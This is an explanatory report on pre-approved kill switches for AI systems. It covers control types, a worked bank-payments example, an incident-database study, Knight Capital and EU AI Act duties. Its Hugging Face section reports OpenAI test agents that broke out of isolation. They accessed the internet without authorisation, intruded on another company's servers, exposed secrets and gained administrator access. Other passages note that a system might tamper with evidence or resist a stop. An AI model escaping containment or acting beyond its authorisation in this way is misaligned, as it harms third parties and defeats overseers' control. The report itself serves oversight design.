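# Pre-approved kill switches for high-risk AI systems: when to require one, how to build and test it, who may use it and how to restart

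## What a pre-approved kill switch is

A kill switch for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a mechanism that halts the system while it is running or cuts off its ability to act, together with the procedure for using that mechanism. The idea comes from industry, where emergency-stop buttons, dead-man's controls and the rods that shut down a nuclear reactor serve the same purpose. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), a technical paper on halting AI systems from outside, argues that an essential feature of those devices is that the power to halt a process lies in its surroundings rather than in the process itself. A kill switch is pre-approved once an organisation has decided, before any incident, what the stop will do, who may use it and under what conditions, so that nobody has to ask permission during the incident.

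Interest in such switches has grown with the spread of agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over several steps and act through tools such as payment systems, databases or code. While a chatbot that gets a fact wrong misinforms its user, an agent acts on the error. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, gives the example of an agent that misremembers a file path and deletes the wrong file. He also notes that the European Union's AI Act calls for a "stop" button or similar procedure in high-risk systems, and that members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026.

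The example used throughout this report is an invented bank that uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent releases 600 payments an hour, averaging 500 euros each, so 300,000 euros leave the bank every hour. Then a fault causes 10% of the payments to go to the wrong account or pay the same invoice a second time. The bank now makes 60 bad payments an hour and loses 30,000 euros an hour for as long as the agent keeps running.

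### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

Risk managers classify controls by what they do about a fault. *Design, implement and evaluate your controls*, guidance from VMIA, the state of Victoria's public insurer, describes three types. A preventive control makes a fault less likely, a detective control reveals it, and a corrective control acts afterwards on its root cause or its consequences. Banks used such controls long before AI. *Internal Control* (2001), a handbook for examiners at the OCC, the US bank regulator, doesn't use these labels but gives examples of two of the types. Requiring a manager's approval and two signatures for any transaction over a set limit is preventive, and reconciling accounts is detective.

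In the supplier payments example, a second signature prevents some wrong payments, and comparing payments with invoices shows which wrong ones got through. The kill switch is the corrective control because it stops the run of bad payments. The University of Exeter's *Risk Control Types Guidance* adds that a detective control needs a corrective one to follow it up. Without a way to stop the agent, a bank with excellent reconciliation would know how much it was losing but couldn't prevent further losses.

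A kill switch could reasonably be classed as both a corrective and a preventive control. The standard ISO/IEC 27002 tags each control by the stage of an incident at which it acts, and a control may carry more than one tag, according to ISO27001security, a reference site on information-security standards. The switch is corrective for the incident as a whole, since something has already gone wrong, and preventive for the next payment in the queue. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* sets a stricter requirement than either, a halt before any harmful action completes. That may be a fair aim for an agent caught partway through a single attack, but the bank can't meet it because its first sign of trouble is a payment that has already gone out. Stopping the agent also leaves the underlying fault in place, which is why returning the system to service takes a separate approval.

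### What the approval covers

Two things need approval in advance, the mechanism and the authority to use it.

The mechanism is the bank's accepted means of halting the agent on the live system. It might be the power to cancel the credentials (the digital keys) that the agent's software uses to reach the payment system. Perez explains that this can work because the model at the centre of an agent only produces requests, such as "pay this invoice", and conventional software carries them out. Revoking that software's credentials will stop it from doing so, whatever the model produces. Stephen Bigelow's guide for the trade publisher TechTarget describes the kill switch both as an integral part of the agent's software and as a separate layer of control outside the model's reasoning. The second description is better, because an agent cannot ignore or disable a control that it has no part in running.

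The authority is the standing permission for a named role, or for an automatic rule, to use that mechanism when stated conditions hold. An organisation can easily have the mechanism without the authority. One published catalogue of controls, myctrl.tools' *AAT-29.13—Agent Kill Switch / User Control*, covers the subject in one sentence, under which authorised users or operators can immediately halt the agent "in case of unexpected behavior or harm". A bank could satisfy that sentence and still not know which user may act or how unexpected the behaviour has to be. Duffus and May (2026), who work for the compliance firm Wolters Kluwer, write that few banks can say who may stop a faulty AI system. Their firm has an interest in the answer, but they propose a sensible remedy, which is to name a person with authority to act and to have vendor contracts grant that authority. The contract matters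 because an outside supplier may run the agent, and permission that a bank gives its own duty officer does not bind the supplier.

There is also a legal argument for settling this before deployment. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) bases it on the ordinary law of negligence. The paper argues that agents have exceeded their instructions often and publicly enough that a deployer ought to foresee such harm, so a responsible director could not authorise an agent without measures that limit its authority and allow someone to revoke it. It calls this revocation "the legal kill switch", which is separate from the technical one. If the bank withdraws the agent's authority at noon but nobody cancels its credentials until 12:10, payments will continue for those ten minutes.

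Even with advance approval, the person on duty has to use judgement. Suppose the bank's rule permits a stop once a set share of payments has no matching invoice. The duty officer must still judge whether the mismatches are real or the invoice records are just late. She may also face a fault that the rule's drafters never imagined. An automatic rule removes her from the decision, so all the judgement happens when the rule is drafted, and nobody is there to notice unusual circumstances.

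Permission to use a kill switch also does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Perez recounts a February 2026 accident at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in which an escalator caught a man's clothing and tightened it around his throat. Anyone present could have pressed the marked stop button, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee did. He died ten days later. An organisation that wants its switch used has to give somebody both the authority and the duty to use it.

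### What the approval is worth

The payments case allows a rough calculation:

loss = hourly loss × (time to detect + time to decide + time to execute)

with the times in hours. Say that the bank takes 10 minutes to notice the fault, 40 minutes to decide and 10 minutes to carry out the stop. The 40 minutes go on finding a manager, explaining the problem and asking the vendor whether the bank may cut the agent off. The total is one hour, and the loss is 30,000 euros. If advance approval cuts the decision to 2 minutes, the total is 22 minutes and the loss is 11,000 euros.

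The faster decision saves 38 minutes, or 19,000 euros at 500 euros a minute. That saving is the same however long the bank takes to notice the fault, but it is a smaller share of the total loss when detection is slow. If the fault had gone unnoticed for six hours, the bank would have lost 205,000 euros with the slow decision and 186,000 with the fast one, and it would do far better to spend its effort on detection. In the original case, even an instant decision would leave a loss of 10,000 euros from the 20 minutes spent detecting the fault and carrying out the decision.

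The formula is accurate only if the fault is steady, every wrong payment is a total loss, and the agent pays at full speed until the stop takes effect. It leaves out the harm done by stopping. The agent was also making 540 correct payments an hour, and after the stop the suppliers due that money have to wait for it. If the alarm was false, the stop delays those payments without preventing any losses.

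### Measures that resemble a kill switch

People use the term "kill switch" loosely, but overriding a single output and throttling are different measures, because neither stops the agent. If a clerk cancels one wrong payment, the other 59 in that hour still go out. Throttling the faulty agent to 60 payments an hour would cut the bank's losses from 30,000 euros an hour to 3,000, which may be a good first move but is not a halt. The proposed US law groups slowing a system with stopping it. According to Daniel Popovski's *AI kill switch no silver bullet*, it would require developers to keep the ability to "slow, suspend or shut down" high-risk systems. Whether a switch should have such graduated settings is a design question.

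Rollback returns a database or a set of files to an earlier state, usually after a stop. A product recall is broader, because the provider that supplied the system takes it back from every deployer (an organisation that uses the system), including those where nothing has gone wrong. Retirement permanently takes a system out of service, normally on a planned date, whereas a kill switch leaves open whether the system will return.

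A pause in development concerns systems that do not exist yet. The bank's agent would keep making payments even if every laboratory suspended training. In July 2026, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Perez observes that such proposals address how fast capabilities grow, but not how to stop a system already in operation.

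### Perez's four questions

The most useful checklist for judging a stop comes from Perez, who built it to compare systems as different as escalators, chemical plants and railways. He asks what can be interrupted (technical affordances), who may interrupt it (interruption authority), on what evidence (epistemic triggers) and whose knowledge counts (epistemic standing). The escalator column below follows his analysis, and the other column applies his questions to the invented bank.

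| Question | Escalator | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| What can be interrupted? | The moving steps, at once and as a rule safely | The agent, or its access to the payment system; payments already sent are out of reach |
| Who may do it? | Anyone present | The duty officer, if the approval names that role; the vendor, for whatever the vendor runs |
| On what evidence? | A hazard in plain sight | A set share of payments with no matching invoice |
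| Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's | Unclear until the bank decides: a clerk's, a supplier's, the vendor's engineer's |

Evidence and knowledge are separate questions. If a supplier telephones to report that the bank has paid her twice, her report may be good evidence of a fault, but the bank's procedure may not count it until an engineer at the vendor has confirmed it. If the engineer takes 38 minutes to answer, the decision again takes 40 minutes, even though the duty officer has full authority to act. A procedure that settles the first three questions but leaves out the last can lose most of the benefit of advance approval.

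Perez thinks agents do badly on all four questions. The developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop only part of the system. The regulated firm largely judges its own evidence, and a capable system might tamper with that evidence. His scheme is a lawyer's untested analysis, so good answers to all four questions do not prove that a stop will work, but a missing answer does show where it is likely to fail.

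### The objection to the word "switch"

Perez objects to the words "switch" and "button" because they make stopping an AI system seem mechanical and binary. An agent's activity may be spread across a model, several tools and a cloud service controlled by different parties, so stopping it at one point can leave it running at another. The words also obscure the people who must decide whether to stop the system and who are accountable if a stop comes too late or should not have happened.

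Popovski, who advises the Governance Institute of Australia on policy, sees the kill switch as a last resort. He argues that "big red button" thinking weakens accountability because it draws attention away from limiting what agents may do and tempts organisations to leave responsibility with the developer.

Both criticisms apply to a bank that adds a stop button to its dashboard and does nothing more. They have much less force against a written procedure that specifies which parts of the system the stop reaches, who may use it and on what evidence. Perez wants law to "design, authorize, sequence, and review" the power to stop, and does not reject the power itself. Popovski wants boards to approve a statement of authority for each agent, with its thresholds and the points at which it must hand over to people, and a pre-approved kill switch would fit into that document. He is right that prevention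 deserves the earlier effort. A check that caught half the wrong payments before they left would halve the hourly loss from 11,000 euros to 5,500, but the switch would still be needed to limit the remaining loss. Only the part of the objection about distribution still stands, because no procedure written inside the bank can pre-approve a stop on equipment that belongs to somebody else and that no contract covers.

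### Completed actions

Stopping a system does not undo what it has already done. In the payments case, 22 wrong payments have left the bank even with the fast response, and recovering the money is separate work that may only partly succeed. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) expresses doubt that kill switches and rollbacks will be effective at all for some agents, particularly those whose actions are consequential and irreversible. That is too pessimistic for the bank, because its loss builds up one payment at a time and every minute saved is worth 500 euros. But the doubt is justified for an agent that can destroy the only copy of a record or send the whole balance abroad in one transfer. The entire loss may then occur within the first second, before anyone has detected anything, and only a preventive control can help.

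## How AI systems have been stopped in practice

In most recorded cases of AI causing harm, nobody stopped the system. The main evidence comes from a preprint by Perez, which includes a study of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms that a nonprofit maintains. Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classify the same 1,400 incidents from 2003 to 2026. The models worked from the same summaries and reports, and neither saw the other's answers.

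They first judged whether AI was central to the harm and removed the 187 incidents where it was not, leaving 1,213. They then recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether a stop would have been possible. Where they disagreed, Perez either ruled on the case himself or applied rules he had fixed before resolving the full set.

### What stopped the systems

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents (80%), nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, an institution usually stopped it. Private organisations did so in 76 cases, typically when a developer withdrew its own product, as Microsoft did in 2016 when it took its chatbot Tay offline within a day. Government agencies ordered the stop in 58 cases and courts in 41, while platforms or cloud providers cut off service in 34. Technical cut-offs acting inside the system in real time stopped it in only 32.

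Perez calls those 32 stops kill switches in the strict sense. They make up 13% of the stops and less than 3% of all the incidents. A broader definition would give a higher figure. If a duty officer at the invented bank cancelled the payment agent's credentials, that would probably count as a private decision in Perez's scheme, although an organisation can approve this kind of stop in advance.

The 972 also include some systems that their owners withdrew. Perez does not count a withdrawal that follows a completed harm. In 2016 a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez does not record this as a stop. He does record one for Uber, which suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. The reason for treating the two cases differently is unclear. Someone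 judging a corrective control should count both withdrawals, because both prevented further harm by the machines.

### What was missing when nothing stopped them

Of the 972 incidents that were not stopped, Perez counts 340 in which a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not available. In 506 of these, nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use an existing means of stopping the system or to compel someone else to use it, and in the remaining 126 the technology was missing.

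His main example of missing authority is COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Researchers and litigants documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, but neither the courts that heard the challenges nor anyone else halted it.

Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle, but his definition of "possible" is broad. He counts a stop as possible in a fatal 2016 crash, in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, even though the technology needed to detect the hazard in time did not yet exist.

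Authority was missing more often than technology in incidents involving non-agentic systems (467 against 71), but technology was missing more often in incidents involving agents (30 against 5) and in those involving physical harm (51 against 13). Perez labels this breakdown exploratory and did not register it as a hypothesis.

The 30 cases should not be read as evidence about software like the bank's payments agent, because Perez also counts cars and robots as agents if they act with little supervision. Of the 30, 15 involve vehicles, 8 involve robots and only 6 involve software agents. Stopping a car safely within a second is a much harder engineering problem than cancelling a payment agent's credentials.

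Agents were also stopped more often than other systems, in 32% of their incidents compared with 18%. Perez cannot say whether this is because institutions are warier of agents or because agents are more dangerous. Systems that resisted a stop appear only twice in his data, but the data end in May 2026, before the events of that July.

### How reliable the counts are

The database contains only reported incidents, and a stop that works early rarely makes news, as would be the case if the bank's duty officer halted the agent after two wrong payments. The study therefore cannot show how often kill switches work, and the 80% figure is not the rate at which faulty AI systems go unstopped.

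Within the database, the finding that 80% of incidents had no stop holds up well. Before disagreements were resolved, the two models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents. Among the 677 incidents that they coded identically throughout, 83% had no stop. When Perez resolved the contested cases the other way, the overall share with no stop rose from 80% to 86%.

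The judgement about whether a stop was possible is less reliable, because the models agreed on it in only about 60% of incidents. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez points out that kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, but 60% agreement is modest even without the correction.

Most of the difficulty is in telling "available but unused" from "possible but absent", where the models' labels differed for 273 of the 972 unstopped incidents. If an operator could have switched off its own system but no law required it to, one coder may call that stop available, and another may say that the authority to require it was absent. Perez counted such cases as "available" where no other rule applied, so the total of 340 for that group may be too high.

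The finding that authority was usually missing depends even more on how Perez's coding rules treat harm from deepfakes and other AI-generated content on platforms. They class it as a legal gap, because he thinks the main things lacking are a duty to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases of missing authority, and both models cited it in 249. Reclassifying the 331 as technical gaps would cut the share of the 632 cases attributed to missing authority from 80% to 28%, while reclassifying only the 249 would cut it to 41%.

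Excluding the deepfake cases gives a share of 58% or 67%, depending on which count is used. This is the better figure for an organisation running its own system, because a kill switch cannot halt a fabricated video already circulating on other people's platforms. Authority is still the more common gap, but by a much smaller margin than in Perez's headline figure.

Finally, Perez is the study's only author, and he designed the categories, ruled on the hard cases and checked the output himself. He deposited his rules in a public registry before applying them to the full set, which limited his freedom to choose convenient answers, but he had already reviewed the models' disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents. He also re-examined 24 cases on which the models agreed and changed the answer in 5. He had picked difficult cases, so the error rate may be lower elsewhere, but the changes show that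 two models can make the same mistake.

### Where advance approval would have helped

The study was not designed to measure the value of approving a stop in advance, and some of its counts are much more relevant to that question than others.

| What happened | Incidents | Bearing on advance approval |
|---|---|---|
| A technical cut-off acted | 32 | Slight; the counts do not show who had approved it |
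| A private organisation stopped the system | 76 | Some; approval might have made the stop faster |
| An agency, court, platform or cloud provider stopped it | 133 | Little; the power lay outside the organisation |
| A stop was available but unused | 340 | The most direct |
| Authority was missing | 506 | Partial; an internal approval cannot bind outsiders |
| Technology was missing | 126 | None until somebody builds the means to stop |

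Even the 340 cases are only an upper limit on how many advance approval could have changed. Some operators may have left a system running because nobody noticed the harm or because they preferred to keep it in service. Approval helps when somebody is willing to stop the system but lacks permission or instructions, and Perez does not count those cases separately.

Many of the 506 concern the power to make an unwilling operator stop, which is a matter for legislatures and regulators rather than internal procedures.

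These counts don't measure how long each stop took, although faster stops are the main expected benefit of advance approval. Individual cases give a better idea of the timing.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars through faulty automated trading. The software, an order router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It was not AI in the modern sense, but the case is closer to the bank's payments agent than most entries in the incident database are, because a fast automated system repeated a costly mistake while people tried to work out what was wrong.

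*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the fault to an incomplete software update. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and the old code there kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades.

Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit.

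Knight's staff could not stop the orders from the screen on which they saw the problem. The monitoring tool had no connection to the router and showed trades only after they had happened. It did not display the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The SEC also found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally.

Staff had access to the live servers and used it to attempt a repair. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which caused those servers to run the old code too and increased the losses. In the SEC's view, the technology staff needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market".

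Knight lost an average of about 10 million dollars a minute over the 45 minutes. The average is only a rough guide, because the losses came from the shares Knight had accumulated and did not build up at a steady rate. Still, it shows how expensive it can be to diagnose a fault while the system is running.

Advance approval would have helped Knight only if it let staff act before they understood the cause. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. A rule that permitted a stop once the position passed a set size would have avoided that difficulty, but it would also have needed a working cut-off. Knight could have built one, because one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their limits on profit and loss.

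Disconnecting the router would have forced customers to wait or go elsewhere, and it normally handled about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares. That disruption seems acceptable compared with a loss on this scale. The SEC wrote its account as a regulator and with hindsight, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

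### A stop by the victim at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, stopped an intrusion by an autonomous agent system that it did not run. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that the company had detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week", but did not know which model powered the system. The first warning came from the company's own monitoring, which uses language models to pick out serious signals from routine security data.

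The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing its models' cybersecurity abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal alert on 19 July drew the company's attention to unusual activity. OpenAI connected that activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its involvement the next day. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own infrastructure before the two companies' teams made contact. Hugging Face had therefore acted at least four days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

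Hugging Face could act first because it was defending its own systems. It could revoke its credentials and rebuild its machines without anyone's permission and without knowing who was behind the intrusion. Similarly, a bank could close its own payment system to a misbehaving agent run by a supplier.

Hugging Face protected itself by stopping the agents at its boundary, but they kept working inside OpenAI's networks for several more days. They continued until 19 July, when they gained administrator access to a computing cluster and OpenAI began to halt the tests.

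The response was also not immediate. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) dates the hacking to 9 to 13 July, citing Hugging Face's analysis, while OpenAI dates the first exposure of secrets on Hugging Face's servers to 11 July. By either account, the agents had days to work, including a weekend. Hugging Face later improved its alerts so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that signals had not reliably reached responders that quickly before.

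In late May, about seven weeks before the July alert, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent communicating and accessing the internet without authorisation. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not appreciate how significant this was, and the tests later resumed. Perez's question about whose knowledge counts applies here. A standing rule that let the team's observation trigger a halt might have ended the episode before it reached another company, but only if the halt had lasted until somebody understood what the agents were doing.

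### How fast organisations think they could act

In a European poll, 59% of respondents said they did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident, and only 21% said it could do so within half an hour. ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who work in fields such as IT audit, security and governance, polled 681 such professionals between 6 and 22 February 2026.

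The poll doesn't establish ISACA's suggestion that in most organisations a faulty system could run unchecked for more than half an hour. An auditor who doesn't know how quickly a system could be stopped may work in the same organisation as an engineer who could cut it off in two minutes. Some of the 21% may also be wrong, because the poll collected opinions and timed no actual stops. The 59% does show that people whose work involves overseeing technology often don't know the procedure. If the duty officer is one of them, the stop will be delayed in an incident even when the mechanism is fast.

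The respondents chose to take part, so their answers cannot be assumed to represent European organisations in general. ISACA also sells training in the skills it says are lacking, so it has an interest in finding a shortage. In the worldwide version of the poll, a similar 56% of more than 3,400 respondents could not say how quickly they could halt a system (ISACA, 2026), but this larger sample was also self-selected.

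Answers to a more specific question in ISACA's full poll were worse, with only 12% of respondents saying that their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. Respondents may easily not know how long it takes to stop an AI system even if a colleague does, but regular tests are harder to miss because they usually involve several departments.

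Half an hour is also a poor standard to apply to every system. It would cost the invented bank 15,000 euros, which it could probably absorb, but at Knight's average rate of loss it would have cost about 300 million dollars.

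## Deciding which systems need one, and what the rules require

Suppose the invented bank also runs a drafting assistant, a language model that drafts letters and memos for twenty employees, who read and correct every draft before using it. If the assistant starts producing nonsense, each employee wastes time worth 40 euros an hour, so half an hour of the fault costs 400 euros, compared with 15,000 for the payments agent. The bank should be able to turn off either system, but only the payments agent is likely to justify a full pre-approved kill switch, with a tested mechanism, a written rule, people on call and a fallback (the manual process or substitute system that carries on essential work after a stop).

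Regulators and risk managers generally handle such differences by sorting systems into tiers and applying stricter controls to the riskier ones. The main reason to do the same with kill switches is that they are expensive to maintain and can cause harm themselves.

### What a kill switch costs

Upkeep and drills take staff time every year, whether or not anything goes wrong. Engineers have to revise the kill switch whenever the agent gains a tool or a set of credentials, since a switch that cancels only the old credentials won't stop an agent that has new ones. Somebody has to be on duty whenever the agent is running, and a realistic drill interrupts the live service.

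Needless stops can also do harm. A stop is needless if there was no fault or if it did more harm than it prevented. If a false alarm halts the payments agent for two hours, 1,200 payments worth 600,000 euros go out late. Perez notes that an unwarranted stop can injure riders even on an escalator. S.B. 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required AI developers to be able to shut down their models, but also to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

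After a stop, somebody else has to do the system's work. If a clerk can pay 30 invoices an hour, the bank needs 20 clerks to keep up with the agent, and it probably bought the agent to avoid employing them. The loss is more serious when the system is itself a protection. Indusface's *An AI Kill Switch Is Only Half the Control* gives the example of a bank that turns off an unreliable fraud-detection model. The bank stops blocking legitimate customers by mistake, but it loses a live defence against fraud until it brings in an older model, fixed rules or human reviewers. Indusface is a security vendor, though the example doesn't depend on its products.

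If a switch stops payments quickly and with few checks, a saboteur who steals the duty officer's login can use it to halt the bank's payments. Extra checks to prevent this would slow the switch down in a real incident. Several agents can share a rota and a drill, which lowers the cost per agent, but a single switch for all of them would also stop the agents that are working properly.

### Selection criteria

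Six properties of a system largely determine whether these costs are worth paying.

| Criterion | Payments agent | Drafting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Severity: how bad a single error can be | Usually 500 euros; far more if one transfer can empty an account | A poor letter, which its author normally corrects |
| Speed: how fast the harm builds up | 30,000 euros an hour | 800 euros an hour |
| Irreversibility: whether anyone can undo the harm | Recovering the money takes time and may fail | The employee deletes the draft |
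| Scale: how many people one fault affects | Any of the bank's suppliers | Twenty employees |
| Autonomy: how much the system does before a person checks | It pays without review | Nothing leaves the bank until somebody has read it |
| Dependence of others: who suffers if the system stops | Suppliers waiting for their money | Hardly anyone; employees can write their own letters |

Autonomy explains most of the difference between the two systems. The assistant's errors do little harm because people read its drafts. If the bank let it write to customers without this review, they would receive its mistakes and the bank could not retract the messages.

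Advance approval to use a kill switch is most useful when losses grow by the minute. If harm builds up over weeks, staff have time to ask for permission, so advance approval adds little. If the loss occurs within a second, no kill switch can act in time to prevent it.

Suppliers who rely on the agent suffer both when it malfunctions and when it is stopped. Their dependence calls for a better fallback, but it doesn't justify leaving out the switch.

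Organisations often score such criteria and take the average, which can hide the most dangerous systems. For example, a controller that opens a gas valve once a day under supervision is slow and small in scale, but a single error could kill someone. If it scores 3 out of 3 for severity and 1 for everything else, its average is only 1.3. The Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), issued in draft in June by the country's central bank, avoids this by directing banks not to let one factor offset another. Its example is a highly material model, whose low complexity should not lower its tier disproportionately.

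The Indian draft bases tiers mainly on a model's importance to the business and its customers and on its complexity, which includes how hard it is to understand and oversee. For AI, it adds how much decisions rely on the model and how much autonomy the bank gives it. Complexity is not among the six criteria above, but it strengthens the case for approving a kill switch in advance. The harder a system is to diagnose, the longer staff will look for the cause of a problem while the system keeps running, as they did at Knight Capital. In the United States, a framework for bank examiners from the OCC (2026) includes an illustrative method for tiering banks' AI systems and agents, and the activities covered include payments.

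### Comparing savings with upkeep

For a system whose faults cost only money, the bank can check the result with a simple calculation:

net benefit per year = (faults per year × saving per fault) − upkeep − (needless stops per year × cost of each)

Advance approval lets the bank stop a faulty payments agent 38 minutes sooner, which saves 19,000 euros per fault. With one fault a year, upkeep of 12,000 euros and no needless stops, the bank is 7,000 euros a year better off. Stopping the drafting assistant 38 minutes sooner saves about 500 euros per fault, so under the same assumptions the bank would be 11,500 euros a year worse off. The assistant would need 24 faults a year for the savings to cover the upkeep, and the bank should replace an assistant that fails that often.

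The gain from advance approval for the payments agent is not large. Advance approval breaks even at one fault every 19 months, and if each needless stop costs 1,500 euros in late fees and staff time, five a year would cancel the gain.

However, the calculation uses a typical fault, and a rare severe one could matter more. If every payment went to the wrong account instead of one in ten, the bank would lose 300,000 euros an hour, and the faster decision would save 190,000 euros. The saving from one such fault in fifteen years would cover the cost of upkeep, but the bank can't reliably estimate how often such faults will happen. The calculation is therefore useful for ruling out clear cases such as the drafting assistant, but the bank shouldn't rely on it for close ones.

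### Injury and rights

The comparison works for supplier payments because the bank bears most of the losses as well as the upkeep. When a system can injure people or deny them something they are entitled to, the harm usually falls on someone other than the organisation doing the calculation. Suppose a welfare agency's AI wrongly rejects 60 claims an hour. The agency saves money on each one, so the fault would appear as a gain in its accounts.

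A company deciding how much to spend on its own kill switch could count the claimants' losses too, but it has no authority comparable to an elected government's to decide what someone else's injury is worth. Elected governments put a price on risks to life when they decide, for example, which roads need crash barriers, but they answer to the people at risk and set those prices in public.

Teichmann points out in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act treats discrimination and loss of privacy as risks alongside physical harm, but sets no numeric threshold for how much of either is acceptable. It leaves developers, standards bodies and regulators to work that out, which he argues takes political and ethical judgement as well as technical analysis.

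Cost still matters to some extent. Teichmann interprets the Act's high-risk tier through a principle from safety engineering, that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. An organisation must keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. By that standard, it could not refuse to spend 12,000 euros on a switch just because it valued the expected harm at 11,000. In practice, an organisation should put any system that could injure people or violate their rights in the higher tier without doing the calculation. It can still choose the cheaper of two designs that protect people equally well.

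### Whether every system should have an off switch

Whatever its tier, nobody should run an AI system that they cannot turn off. A tested procedure with advance approval costs far more than the ability to turn a system off, and the drafting assistant does not need one. An administrator can disable it by closing its accounts. If she first spends 40 minutes finding out whether she is allowed to, the bank loses about 530 euros, which is tolerable because the bank saves the cost of running drills.

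Every system should therefore have at least a written note of how to turn it off and who has the access to do it. The note takes an hour to write. Higher-risk systems also need a trigger condition, a named person with standing permission to turn the system off, regular tests and a fallback.

Some organisations will put a system in the wrong tier and may only find out when it fails. The minimum standard limits the damage, because somebody can still stop the system, even if slowly. Requiring the full apparatus everywhere would avoid the mistake, but at 12,000 euros per system, a bank with fifty AI systems would spend 600,000 euros a year. Its staff would also have to keep fifty procedures current and would probably neglect many of them.

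### General-purpose agents

Risk tiers usually depend on a system's intended use, as they do in the AI Act, but intended use is a poor guide to what a general-purpose agent can do. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the Act covers most agents but does not necessarily classify them as high-risk. The paper also argues that the Act assumes risks stay fairly stable after deployment, an unrealistic assumption for a system that plans and adapts.

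The bank might classify the drafting assistant as low-risk because its purpose is to help with correspondence. Someone might later connect it to the mail server so it can send routine replies, and then to the invoice system so it can answer suppliers' questions and correct small errors. Although its stated purpose wouldn't have changed, it could then do much of the harm that the payments agent can.

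This is a serious objection to legal categories, but an organisation can avoid the problem in its own policy by basing an agent's tier on the most harmful action its credentials allow, and reassessing it whenever someone adds a tool. The Indian draft similarly calls for a review of every model's tier at least once a year, and earlier if a specific event warrants it. Some agents will be in a high tier because of access they never use. The simplest remedy is to remove that access, which also makes the agents safer.

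Permissions are still an incomplete guide, because a capable agent may obtain access that nobody gave it. The OpenAI agents that compromised Hugging Face were in an internal test that was supposed to isolate them, so a list of deployed products and their credentials would not have revealed the danger. Systems under test also need a tier, and whoever sets it for systems with advanced hacking skills should assume that containment may fail.

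### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for stopping a high-risk system between the provider that supplies it and the deployer that uses it. Perez analyses the four provisions that matter most and identifies most of the gaps in the last column.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | Provider | A system that the deployer's overseers can interrupt with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state | What a safe state is |
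| 20 | Provider | Corrective action if the system breaches the Act, which may include disabling or recalling it | Who confirms that the system has ceased to run |
| 25 | Any firm that puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or gives a system a new, high-risk purpose | The provider's duties | How that firm can stop a model that somebody else runs |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitoring, and suspension of use if there is reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed | How the deployer will discover such a risk |

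The provider must include the oversight measures in its technical documentation and in its instructions for the deployer. Article 26(2) adds that the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These provisions cover much of what a pre-approved kill switch requires, including a mechanism and someone with the authority to use it. They leave the deployer to decide what evidence justifies a stop and how quickly it should happen.

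The deployer itself judges whether it has reason to suspend the system, by monitoring it against the provider's instructions. Perez criticises this because the deployer's duty extends to risks that the instructions overlook, but the Act gives it no independent means of finding them. A bank can partly make up for this by setting its own trigger conditions, which the Act does not prevent.

The Act is more precise about who must tell whom. A deployer that suspends a system must inform the provider or distributor and the national authority, and a provider that takes corrective action must inform its distributors, deployers and importers. The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died and 2 for certain kinds, such as a widespread infringement. These deadlines suit an investigation, but the invented bank would lose 1.44 million euros in just two days.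 A deployer therefore has to be able to stop using a system without waiting for anyone to send or answer a notice.

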